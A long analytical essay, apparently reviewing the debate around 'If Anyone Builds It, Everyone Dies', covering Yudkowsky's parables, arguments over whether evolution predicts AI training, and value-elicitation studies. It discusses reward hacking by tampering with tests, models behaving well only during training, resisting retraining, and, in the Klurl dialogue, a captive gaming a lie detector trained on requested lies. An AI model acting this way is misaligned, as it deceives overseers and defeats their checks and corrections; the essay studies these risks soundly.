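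She is probably right that aliens wouldn't acquire a taste for primes. But an alien that cared slightly about what birds want could build them correct nests without sharing that taste, much as people put up nest boxes they have no wish to live in. Christiano had this slight kindness in mind, and the boy-bird never asks about it.

The girl-bird says the birds and the aliens might be friends, because love and friendship seem to her less complicated than humour and less dependent on accidents of history. She can imagine them arising in quite a few evolved species. When the boy-bird asks about a mechanical creature that the aliens might accidentally create, she fears that would be worse. She is less optimistic that such a creature would have love or friendship, because building a machine is so different from evolution.

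Yudkowsky's earlier stories don't make this distinction. Biko's machine was dangerous because it had the wrong number in its scoring rule, and nobody in the story wondered whether an evolved alien would have been safer. Soares had been making the distinction in essays since 2022. The girl-bird presents it to a wider audience but leaves out his reasons, saying only that the two processes differ. Very different processes can produce similar results, as they did with bats and aeroplanes, which both fly, so she hasn't explained why a machine would be less likely to make friends.

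Some people wouldn't mind if machines replaced us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI with rewards, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans also had predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer him on another page of the site, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They would welcome strange alien civilizations, and they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to leave the galaxies lifeless. They argue that most possible minds don't value the flourishing of others, and that the first such mind to gain enough power could prevent any others from arising. They can imagine people in the distant future wanting a few neighbours who care nothing for variety or sentience, which might include the Ant Queen, provided those neighbours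 never hold absolute power.

### The lottery ticket

*IABIED misc discussion thread* quotes the passage immediately after the parable, in which Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to AI. They write that most evolved species would not choose a civilization in which every home contained a large prime number of stones. This is as easy to predict as a lottery ticket losing, they say, because there are so many other ways to be. Similarly, they argue that most powerful AIs created by anything like current methods would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people.

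The claim about homes depends on how the builders choose their numbers. A quarter of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime. If the builders of 100 homes each pick a number in that range at random, the chance that every home gets a prime is 0.25<sup>100</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. If they all follow one standard plan whose number somebody picked at random, the chance is 1 in 4. The possible arrangements are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which chance is right by counting them.

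The reader who quoted the passage made much the same objection to the claim about AI as Gyges does. The number of possible preferences gives some reason to worry, but it doesn't by itself show that AI developers, who are aiming at a target, will miss it. Another reader called the mistake the "random potshot" fallacy, because it treats building an AI as picking at random from all possible minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from what gradient descent tends to produce, and they mention current methods in the passage itself. But the comparison with a lottery ticket adds little to that argument, and the girl-bird's remarks count against the comparison. Love is one of countless things a species might value, yet she expects quite a few species to have it, presumably because it solves problems that evolving species often face. If evolution can favour love that strongly, the number of alternatives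 doesn't show that training won't favour it too.

In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, a self-described rationalist, quotes a later line from the same chapter that again compares a flourishing human future to a prime number of stones. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares found the point so obvious that they resented having to defend it. They go on to answer several objections, including that an AI might find humans useful, trade with them or keep them as pets. Collier considered some of the answers good, but noted that people had already given all of them in 2008.

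Several reviewers enjoyed the parables, but few seem to have changed their minds because of them. Johnson found them fun and thought they probably explained the book's popularity, but they didn't persuade him, because a writer can twist a story to prove almost anything. He quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who called the fiction and analogies "a distraction, and a poor substitute for arguments". Transformer's *Book Review* judged the parables often effective but needlessly self-referential, citing one that begins by reminding readers that it is just a parable. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called them Just So Stories and described the argument as urgent but poorly developed, while Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that they stood in for evidence. Huntington (2026), a doctor writing in the journal *Family Medicine*, was less critical,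 saying that the book's fables and historical examples explain where AI is heading without a shrill tone. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praised the writing throughout and called the audiobook narrator's performance of the parables hilarious, but had one big disagreement with the book. Johnson's complaint is fair if a parable is supposed to be proof, but the bird parable is better suited to showing that readers can understand the birds' rule better than the birds do and still not want thirteen stones in their own homes.

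### Two machines on their way to Earth

In October 2025, a month after the book appeared, Yudkowsky published "On Fleshling Safety", a 23,000-word dialogue that he described as nonfiction with a fictional frame. Its characters are machines who regard their own kind of mind as normal, and humans are the strange new intelligence whose values nobody designed.

Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names play on those of the robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, build space stations and other marvels. Long ago Trapaucius placed a simple self-copying chemical system on an empty planet to see whether intelligence could evolve from it. When he last checked, 20,000 years ago, some "fleshlings" were hunting with bows and arrows. This alarms Klurl, who insists on going there at once, and the two argue for most of the journey.

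Klurl and Trapaucius first argue about what fleshlings can do. Trapaucius is certain that fleshlings can't have built nuclear weapons, because they are too weak to spin a centrifuge, die before they could learn all the necessary skills, and can't multiply 64-bit numbers even after a lifetime of practice. Klurl answers that a creature with weak hands can build a machine to do the spinning, and that workers can divide up a project that none of them fully understands. When Klurl and Trapaucius arrive, they find thousands of warheads. Trapaucius says this proves him right, because the missiles are too slow to take their ship by surprise.

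Most of the dialogue is about what fleshlings want. Machine parents give every child *korrigibility*, a readiness to let its maker correct its goals. AI researchers use "corrigibility" for a similar property they would like AI systems to have. Trapaucius plans to introduce himself to the fleshlings as their creator, tell them what to want and collect their precious metals. He first expects half the metals, and the share he expects grows as the argument goes on.

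Trapaucius considers korrigibility the natural way for any mind to think. He says a maker decides what its creation is for, so the creation ought to adopt that purpose as its own, which is also simpler than tracking two purposes. He thinks evolution must have had the same result, because children who ignored their parents would walk off cliffs. He has also seen young fleshlings obey. They sometimes disobey, but fleshlings make mistakes at everything, so korrigibility plus errors seems to him the simplest theory.

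Klurl replies that many other drives would produce the same behaviour. Fleshlings might feel attached to their relatives, copy skilled adults and suspect that a parent knows something they don't. He calls these hypothetical drives "love", "imitation" and "respect". A creature with them would often listen to its parents but might see no reason to hand its wealth to a stranger in a spaceship.

Suppose a child obeys 90 out of 100 instructions. Korrigibility with a 10 percent error rate and Klurl's mixture of drives both fit this record. But the first theory predicts that the fleshlings will carry out about nine in ten of Trapaucius's orders, while under the second they might carry out none. The ten failures could help decide between the theories. Random errors would be spread over all kinds of instructions, whereas a child with its own aims would disobey mainly when it wanted something else.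 Trapaucius discards this evidence by calling every failure an error.

Klurl also disputes that korrigibility is simple. The machines' word for it is short, but the drive takes many kilobytes of code and data. It seems simple to Trapaucius because his mind already contains that code. Evolution had no such code to start from, so it never had korrigible children to select over disobedient ones. Klurl calls this mistake mechanomorphism. Trapaucius is making the equivalent, about humans, of the mistake Yudkowsky had accused human writers of in his essay on funny suits.

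As a precedent, Klurl describes biologists' old hope that foxes would limit their own breeding to spare the rabbits. When he lets Trapaucius guess what evolution would do, Trapaucius proposes first restraint and then group selection. Klurl tells him that when experimenters selected whole populations for slow growth, fertility fell in some groups, but individuals also ate one another's young. This account is closer than Yudkowsky's 2007 essay to what Wade told Carlsmith about his beetles.

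### How strong a filter has to be

Trapaucius protests that Klurl keeps mentioning the number of possible minds as though evolution had picked one at random. Readers of the book had just objected to the lottery ticket on the same grounds, and Klurl gives a more careful answer than the birds' parable does. He says the number of possibilities isn't enough, because each one has some initial probability, and whatever we know about evolution raises or lowers it.

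He uses their own work as an example. A customer who orders a space station from them can't predict where they will put any one tile, but can predict that visitors will like the result. Almost no arrangement of metal is a good space station, yet skilled builders find one every time because their skill is an extremely strong filter. A narrow target can therefore be hit if something selects for it strongly enough.

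If evolution favours korrigibility by 10 to 1 over each of 1,000 rival drives that would also keep children alive, the chance of korrigibility is 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent. If there are only ten rivals and evolution favours korrigibility over each by a trillion to one, korrigibility is practically certain. Trapaucius keeps naming pressures towards korrigibility, such as a child's need for guidance, but he never shows that they favour it over love and respect, which would also lead a child to accept guidance.

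Klurl doesn't estimate the number of rivals either, and Trapaucius's chance of getting the metals also depends on what those rivals would lead to. If 400 of the 1,000 would also make the fleshlings hand over their metals, his chance rises to 410/1,010, or about 41 percent. Klurl thinks that even partial matches are rare. As an analogy, he says a crude random text generator would need longer than the age of the universe to reproduce just the plot of one play by "Shake-sphere". But evolved drives may be much less varied than random text. One commenter wanted a quantitative case grounded in reality, because without one a doubter can say that the filter looks strong enough.

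Trapaucius eventually falls back on arguing that the world is so complicated that Klurl is bound to be wrong somewhere, and that it would take only one complication to make the fleshlings obedient. Klurl compares him to a child who won't tidy its room because the world is complicated and something might tidy it. Complications can change the outcome in many ways, and very few of them would make the room tidy.

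### Karissa Sivar and the mountain

The machines learn from the planet's internet that many fleshlings worship a creator and think it wicked to refuse him anything. Trapaucius declares victory. Klurl suspects that the fleshlings have extended their feelings about parents to an imagined parent of all parents, and that they may not recognize Trapaucius as that parent.

To find out, the machines seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and question her by remote control. Trapaucius wants to build a lie detector first, so he orders her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly while instruments record her body's responses. Karissa has read about the tests that Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, run on language models, and has often imagined herself in the model's place. When she is told to give a wrong answer to 3 + 3, she tenses her muscles, concentrates on her fear and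 says "Seven!" in a higher voice. She hopes the detector will be trained on these obvious signs and miss subtler ones when she has something to hide.

Trapaucius then asks whether he should leave his ship unprotected, and she says no. He takes this as proof that she means no harm, though Klurl points out that a prisoner wouldn't need to be very clever to see through the question. When the machines grow impatient with her slow speech, she suggests they leave all their data and come back later, and they do.

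Her trick exposes a weakness in any lie detector trained on lies told on request, because the subject can choose what those lies look like. The trick would be harder to use on examiners who could read her thoughts directly, but Trapaucius had decided long before that human brains were too tedious to decode.

After the visit, Earth's countries and companies race to build AI, ignoring people who warn that real superintelligences shouldn't have needed humans to refine their iridium. Just before one of the new AIs becomes superintelligent, a device inside a mountain explodes and boils the oceans. Trapaucius had unknowingly built it billions of years earlier. Every machine mind contains hidden circuitry that it copies into its children without knowing. The circuitry serves a being called only Something, which may have begun as a kind of language model and came to prefer a certain sort of conversation.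 A true superintelligence would solve every problem at once and leave nothing to discuss, so Something doesn't allow any more of them.

Klurl's precautions were therefore unnecessary. One commenter observed that Trapaucius was right to take comfort from the galaxy's long record of safety, because something was protecting it, but saw no sign that anything protects us in the same way. The two machines illustrate Klurl's warning better than the fleshlings do. They had behaved like independent people for ages, and nothing in their behaviour revealed the purpose that would lead to a planet's destruction. Trapaucius returns for his iridium, finds ash, and is especially annoyed that he can no longer win the argument.

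### Whether Klurl was only lucky

One commenter thought the dialogue was rigged and accused it of relying on fictional evidence, a fallacy Yudkowsky had named. Klurl has never seen a human being, yet he suggests love, respect, markets and nuclear weapons, and the commenter argued that readers find him wise because they know all of these exist. The commenter wrote a parody in which two characters discuss a device that produces random numbers. One fears that the next number will be 8,888,888,888 and easily refutes the other's silly reasons for doubting it. The device then displays that number. Refuting bad arguments had given the character no reason to expect it, and the commenter thought Klurl's correct guesses were equally unjustified.

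Another reader replied that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius is too confident, and offers love and respect only as examples of what else might happen. The reader also argued that a real example is fairer than an invented one, because nobody can object that it is impossible. The reader imagined a story in which a gambler wishes on a star for a royal flush and draws a full house. A full house is unlikely, but choosing it is fair, since almost any other hand would have made the same point about wishing. The critic answered that Yudkowsky could have shown many near misses instead.

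The reply is right about the logic. Humans sometimes obey their parents without being korrigible, and that one case is enough to refute Trapaucius's claim that evolution had to make them korrigible. But Klurl's run of correct guesses makes alien minds look easier to predict than they would be. A third commenter suggested a simple fix, which was to have Klurl also make some funny wrong guesses, such as that young fleshlings feel compelled to role-play as their ancestors.

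Klurl's success can also count against his argument. One reader argued that if he could get near human values just by thinking about evolution, then evolution must narrow the possibilities a good deal, and something close to korrigibility can't be astronomically unlikely. Another reader expected that a robot who proved it had created us and asked for a tenth of our iridium would get some of it, along with a few volunteers for new values. That seems realistic, and it is more compliance than one would expect from Klurl's argument, though far less than letting our maker decide what we want.

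Another commenter doubted that any defender of today's AI shares Trapaucius's belief that obedience is natural to every mind. People who consider Anthropic's Claude fairly obedient claim only that its later training pointed it towards following instructions, a pattern already present in the human writing it had learned from, and that this carries over to new situations well enough for their purposes. The commenter allowed that these people might be deluded but didn't think the dialogue showed why.

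The same commenter returned to Trapaucius's remark that, by Klurl's reasoning, the planets might obey any of a million laws and fly off into space. Klurl had answered that planets follow their law precisely. But Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong, and it was still good enough to land people on the Moon. Perhaps our account of what an AI wants can also be slightly wrong and still safe to rely on. However, engineers could trust Newton's law because they could use relativity to calculate how small its errors would be, and nobody has a comparable theory of trained models.

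Yudkowsky said in the comments that he was arguing with some effective altruists who still tell him that training gives an AI a reason to have the motives its trainers want, and that gradient descent doesn't choose a mind at random. He thinks the training data leave those motives underdetermined, as a child's obedience did for Trapaucius. One reader pointed out that a sceptic could use the same argument to ask why training should produce the coherent, dangerous motives that Yudkowsky fears.

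Trapaucius is also an unusually negligent maker. He started life on Earth, left it alone for most of its history and never tried to breed fleshlings for obedience. One commenter expected people to put many orders of magnitude more effort into AI than he put into the fleshlings, though another replied that they spend far more on making AI capable than making it safe. Developers choose the examples an AI learns from and the behaviour they reward, and they can correct it thousands of times before releasing it. The fleshlings are a useful guide to such an AI only if natural selection and gradient descent shape minds in similar ways.

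## 2022 to 2026: whether natural selection is a guide to training

Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection and gradient descent are alike in the way that matters. Natural selection kept whichever genes left more copies, regardless of what our ancestors wanted. Gradient descent likewise keeps whichever adjustments lower a model's measured error, and nobody specifies the wants that may form during training. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", depends on this resemblance.

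### The argument from ice cream

The chapter's argument, which the alien stories also invite, has four steps.

1. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, which was passing on copies of their genes, through their own children or through relatives. Biologists call success at this *inclusive genetic fitness*.
2. The minds that resulted want other things, such as sweet food, sex and company, and they go on wanting them when this no longer spreads their genes.
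3. Gradient descent also selects on outward results. It reinforces what a model does, whatever the model's reason for doing it.
4. A trained model will therefore want things that its makers did not intend.

The book illustrates the second step with ice cream. Aliens who knew that our ancestors needed energy and salt might predict that we would love bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, but most people would rather have ice cream. A LessWrong contributor later made the dish and found it surprisingly good. *IABIED Book Review*, a post that summarizes the book's case and the replies to it, explains that two aliens in the chapter argue in advance about what humans will want. One expects humans to eat only what nourishes them and to have sex only to produce children, while the other expects them to love whatever used to go along with having descendants. The second alien is right, since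 people invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

The fourth step infers a general claim from one case. The weaker version of the claim is that a mind can do well at what its training measured and still want something else, and a single example is enough to show that. The book's argument depends on a much stronger version, that a powerful AI's wants will almost certainly be so far from ours that people would not survive them. Humans are weak evidence for the stronger version because they are one species and most of them still want children.

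Evidence from outside biology also supports the modest version. The same review describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

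The researchers could have prevented this by moving the coin during training, but only if they had noticed that reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were different goals. That difference is easy to notice in a game with one coin, but harder to notice when a model is trained to be helpful and might learn to seem helpful instead.

### What fits in a genome

Quintin Pope, a researcher at Oregon State University, argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that the third step leaves out a large difference between natural selection and AI training. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Selection acted on genes rather than on human desires. The genes set up a brain that learns and some built-in rewards, and each brain then acquired its desires from experience. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that does the thinking.

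Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how genes can influence desires indirectly. Much of the brain is a general learning system, built in much the same way across mammals. A second, mostly innate system steers it by determining what feels rewarding. Young squirrels pay attention to acorns, and beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. A beaver's genes don't need to contain a plan for a dam if the beaver enjoys handling sticks and can learn the rest.

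Pope said that a genome has very few parameters compared with a modern neural network, but he gave no figures. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold about 6.2 billion bits. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections that change as it learns. Even if the genome described nothing except synapses, it would have about one bit for every 16,000 of them. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and gradient descent can adjust every one of them at every step. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

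The comparison shows why genes could not have specified most of what a person will believe or love. They had to rely on crude signals such as sweetness, which things other than nutritious food can also trigger. A developer can give a model much more detailed guidance, so the gap between what spreads our genes and what we want is a poor measure of how far a trained model will depart from its developer's intentions.

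However, a network's size doesn't determine how much guidance it gets. A pass or fail on a programming task conveys at most one bit, so a million such grades convey at most 125 kilobytes, far less than a genome. A language model's training text conveys vastly more, but the model directly learns from it only which words people tend to write next. Adjusting every parameter also doesn't mean choosing what each one does. Gradient descent could have made the CoinRun player seek coins by changing its parameters slightly, but the player's score was already good, so there was no error to correct.

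Pope's best point is that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others, and people who couldn't think about fitness couldn't differ in how much they cared about it. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about kindness, honesty and what its developers hope for. It can represent these things, so training can at least strengthen a concern for them.

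This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that training will make the model value the right concept. The cube-maker who passes an ethics exam also has the concept of kindness. One commenter asked Pope how an AI could learn to value doing what is right when professional philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Pope and Belrose against the analogy

Pope wanted people to study how individual humans acquire their values, because there are billions of humans to learn from and our species evolved only once. He suggested that people thinking about an AI's values give about 60 percent of the weight to human learning, about 4 percent to evolution, and the rest to other evidence, such as economics and experiments on AI. He later wrote that he had shifted a good deal of weight to the experiments.

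He next criticised the idea of the *sharp left turn*, Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Soares again cited human evolution as a precedent. Apes that had evolved to survive on the savannah later reached the Moon, and along the way they stopped doing what had spread their genes.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argued that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on some of what they learned, while other animals lose nearly all of it at death. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, Pope calculated, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers don't train billions of short-lived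 learners and discard what they know, so they have no similar loss to fix. Pope compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but the only lesson for other manufacturers is to avoid using landmines.

The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The essay makes a good case that the human leap was fast for reasons specific to humans. Pope allowed that AI might still improve very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research, which it has since begun to do. He thought people should study those ways directly.

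Pope also denied that ice cream is an example of training gone wrong. No one was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. A modern child starts learning from scratch, eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to like it, as one would expect of a learner that repeats whatever brings a reward. On this view, ancient and modern people differ because they had different training.

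That is correct about the child. But natural selection produced her taste for sugar before ice cream existed, and in that respect the supermarket is a new situation. Which description is more useful depends on what developers do. Developers who wrote only a set of rewards and left an AI to learn from the world for decades would be in evolution's position, while those who train the finished network themselves and keep checking it are more like the child's parents.

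In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman instead compares the long training of a network to evolution, and compares learning to what happens when the finished model picks up a new task from examples in a prompt. He adds that, under a few assumptions, evolution changes a trait on average in the direction that raises fitness most steeply, which makes it a very inefficient kind of gradient descent. This does make the two processes more alike mathematically, but it describes how the parameters change, whatever the parameters are, while Pope's objection was that the parameters evolution changes build a learner and the ones training changes are the learner.

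Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, questioned whether selection had failed at all. Human intelligence has greatly multiplied the number of copies of human genes. He argued that if clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out that way, such as the ruins of elephant cities. But if intelligence like ours is rare, there may never have been an earlier species to fail. Birth rates in most countries are now below replacement level, and cheap, reliable contraception is only decades old, so it is too early to say how the human case will end.

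Late in 2023 Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, published the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk that AI would cause human extinction at about 1 percent. They said a neural network is a white box, since its developers can read and change every parameter, whereas nobody can do this to a brain. They thought gradient descent would make it hard for a model to plot in secret, because it would repurpose the circuitry involved to improve the model's score.

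In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares answered that there is a huge gap between having a model's parameters and understanding them. Pope replied in a comment on the post that Soares had missed the point. He argued that white-box methods steer a system better than methods that can only reward and punish it from outside, even if the person using them doesn't understand how the system works. Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't require understanding, but people need understanding, or a very good test, to tell whether they got the result they wanted. Soares added that a fatal mistake leaves nobody to retrain the model.

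Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, raised a different difficulty in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts don't erase it. So a learning process that constantly adjusts a brain doesn't necessarily remove everything useless to the current task. Gradient descent may remove such things more thoroughly than learning in the brain does, but it would find little to correct in a model that planned to behave well throughout its training.

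Pope still held that analogies with evolution are bad. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope explained that he rejected two uses of the human case. One treats our leap in abilities as evidence that AI will make a similar leap. The other gives up that claim but still tries to use evolution as a guide to some other aspect of AI. Rejecting the second use seems too strict. CoinRun shows that a learner can score well for the wrong reason, and evolution is a vivid example of the same thing, even if we can't use it to predict how often this will happen.

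### Moneylenders and homemade cookies

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the case for lifetime learning again in November 2025, this time against the book itself. Like Pope, they argued that selection affects behaviour only through the genome, and that gradient descent resembles the learning that goes on in a brain. They said that if a culture universally regards lending money at interest as immoral, we can predict with high reliability that a child who grows up there will think so too, and they concluded that "You do get what you train for."

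Cosimo de' Medici is a historical case close to theirs. He grew up in the medieval Church, which condemned usury, but ran one of Europe's largest banks, which earned interest disguised as profit on currency exchange. He reportedly paid to rebuild a convent because his conscience troubled him. His upbringing gave him the belief that usury was wrong, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but he became a moneylender anyway. Someone who wanted an AI that didn't lend at interest would not be satisfied with one that did and felt guilty about it.

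Pope had already conceded that individual humans don't aim at the reward that trains them. You would probably refuse to press a button that would flood your brain with reward but kill a member of your family. You learned to love your family partly because their company was rewarding, and now you care about them more than about the reward. Pope found this encouraging, since it means that a person who grew up with dogs and loves them would not wipe dogs out on becoming very powerful. It might also worry a developer, because bad values that form early can outlast the rewards that produced them, just as good ones can.

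A child is also born with social drives that an AI may lack. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes these drives, including what he calls Approval Reward, and doubts that kindness and deference are as natural to minds in general as they seem to us. If he is right, the child in the anti-lending culture learns that adults disapprove of moneylenders and also that their disapproval hurts. A model could learn about the disapproval from reading without experiencing anything like the hurt. Barnett and colleagues treat learning as what the child and the model share, but the child's genes had already made it care about what it learned.

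Language models have one advantage over any evolved alien because they learn mostly from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that what such a model says is poor evidence of its motives. Its developers trained it to imitate people and then to play a friendly assistant, so one would expect it to sound friendly whether or not it is. Similarly, an actor needs to know how nurses feel to play one convincingly, but he may not want to look after anyone.

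Barnett and colleagues objected that this reasoning would cast doubt on anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are unkind. Nobody takes this seriously without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that listing possible motives proves nothing. But we trust the coworker because we have met many other coworkers, who had brains like ours and almost never poisoned anyone. People have only a few years' experience with language models, and none with models powerful enough to gain by turning on their makers, so we have less reason to trust a model than the coworker.

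Imitation is also only part of the training. Developers now use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. If the reward depends on passing a set of tests, a model can earn it by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Human text includes descriptions of both, and its writers mostly condemn tampering, but both earn the same reward unless the checking program detects the difference. Barnett and colleagues themselves list this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, among the most plausible risks from AI. As such tasks make up more of a model's training, its exposure to human text guarantees less about how it will behave.

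### Breeders and demigods

The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares AI developers to breeders rather than to evolution, because developers test each model and correct its faults in the next. People who bred dogs for friendliness mostly got friendly dogs, although no dog understands what it was bred for.

The comparison with dog breeding fits modern training better than the ice cream example does, and it includes failures. Breeders who wanted flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for appearance at shows. A breeder can also see whether a dog bites, without having to wonder whether it is hiding its aggression until it is sold.

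Barnett and colleagues expect this cycle of testing and correction to work for AI as it did for cars and planes, and they say it made OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the cycle stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because a fix tested only on weaker systems must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which can't take over the world but can't simply be switched off either. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. This is persuasive about faults that appear in the middle range, but the disagreement is about whether some faults would stay hidden until later. The history of planes doesn't help settle that, because a plane can't recognize a test flight and behave differently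 during it.

Byrnes tried to be fair to both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training, and preferred to compare the genome to a developer's code, a human lifetime to a training run, and an adult to a trained model. But he thought a better analogy would still support much of the original worry, and he invented a story to illustrate this.

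In the story, a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to spread their genes but can't put that goal into their heads, so she gives them a brain that learns and a set of innate drives. Pain is meant to keep them from injury, and a taste for sugar to lead them to good food. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Men don't offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm, because hardly anyone cares about spreading genes as such.

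Ev is an intelligent designer who tested her work, so Pope's complaint about a blind process with a tiny genome doesn't apply to her. Her creatures still surprised her because they kept inventing things. Byrnes says that open-ended progress takes the ability to come up with ideas, tell which ones make sense, and build on those that do. Each round gives the creatures options that Ev never tested. They find out that a bridge design is wrong when the bridge falls down, but they get no such signal when their desires drift away from what Ev had in mind.

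The story doesn't settle whether Ev should be disappointed. If people replace their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might consider her plan a brilliant success or a complete failure, depending on what she had wanted. Byrnes notes that either goal would have led her to build the same people. A developer who can't say precisely what "helpful" should mean in a world full of new inventions is in a similar position.

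Two optimists, Pope and Beren Millidge, think that good values may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than abilities do, since it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody had thought of yet, and could ask when unsure. Byrnes accepts this for an AI whose wish to help is robust, but doubts that the wish would survive many rounds of new ideas, including the AI's new ideas about itself.

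Ev also left for 100,000 years, which no sensible developer would do, and Byrnes calls close supervision a big difference between the two cases. He thinks supervision works now because people take part in nearly every step, but he expects it to weaken as AI systems work out more by themselves. A reader objected that language models get a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev conveyed through a few crude drives, and that steady progress gives developers time to correct each generation. Byrnes replied that the models of early 2025 could not settle the matter because they did not yet keep learning without limit, as humanity has.

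That reply protects his view from most of the evidence then available, much as Barnett and colleagues say the book's argument is protected from all of it. But he does say what would count as a test. When Byrnes wrote, AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved some, so that part of his estimate is out of date. An AI that works for months on its own discoveries, in fields where no program can check the answer, would be a much better test than a chatbot of whether an AI's motives last.

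### Which parts of the stories depend on evolution

The Babyeaters' morality could hardly have come from anything but evolution, because it required crowded pens and wars of extermination between tribes. A trained model has no young and no tribe, and nothing in gradient descent would push it towards the winnowing. The parental love that makes the eating holy also has no obvious counterpart in training.

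The way the Babyeaters' values changed is less peculiar to them. Selection could only modify feelings they already had, so it made their sense of honour out of their approval of the winnowing. Gradient descent also modifies a working network in small steps, so rewards in the last stage of training act on whatever the earlier stages left behind. This may be good news for language models, because their earlier training is largely on human writing. Honesty that grows out of human ideas about honesty should be easier for us to live with than the Babyeaters' version.

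The Babyeaters also kept the winnowing after it stopped being useful. Any mind that judges proposed changes by its existing values might do the same, as Biko's machine did with its heaps of 91. But nobody had power over the Babyeaters until the other ships arrived, whereas developers can retrain a model without its agreement. A model's attachment to its values becomes dangerous when the model can resist retraining or hide the need for it.

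The Pebblesorters' story depends much less on their origins. Yudkowsky suggested two, sexual selection and a maker who abandoned them, and the plot works equally well with either. Sexual selection doesn't fit a language model, which has no mates, but the abandoned creation is close to the story of Ev. The Pebblesorters' devotion to a single value is harder to match. Evolution gave humans dozens of drives, and a model that has learned from millions of writers and then from many kinds of task would presumably end up with a mixture too. Biko's machine has a single goal only because Biko wrote its scoring rule by hand, and nobody sets a language model's goals that way.

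The Pebblesorters' inability to state the rule they follow does carry over to training. A trained model's parameters contain whatever rule it has learned but don't display it, and the people who train it can't write out what they mean by "good". They can give the model more judged examples, and they should, because each new verdict rules out some of the wrong rules. But they can only give verdicts on examples they are able to judge, and they can be confident and wrong, as Biko was about the heap of 91 (7 × 13).

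## 2025 and 2026: what trained models show about their own values

Researchers can't read a language model's goals directly from its parameters, so they have to infer them from what the model chooses, how it fails and how its behaviour changes during training. They have asked whether a model's preferences are coherent, whether they resemble human preferences, and whether they last as the model becomes more capable. The Babyeaters' preferences were coherent, horrified people and lasted through every advance in their technology. A real model could have any one of these properties without the others, and most studies can test for only one.

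### A kayak or a carbon tax

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, the United States adopting a carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models of very different sizes two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the most informative ones, mainly pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes it had rarely compared.

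They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so each score is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ),

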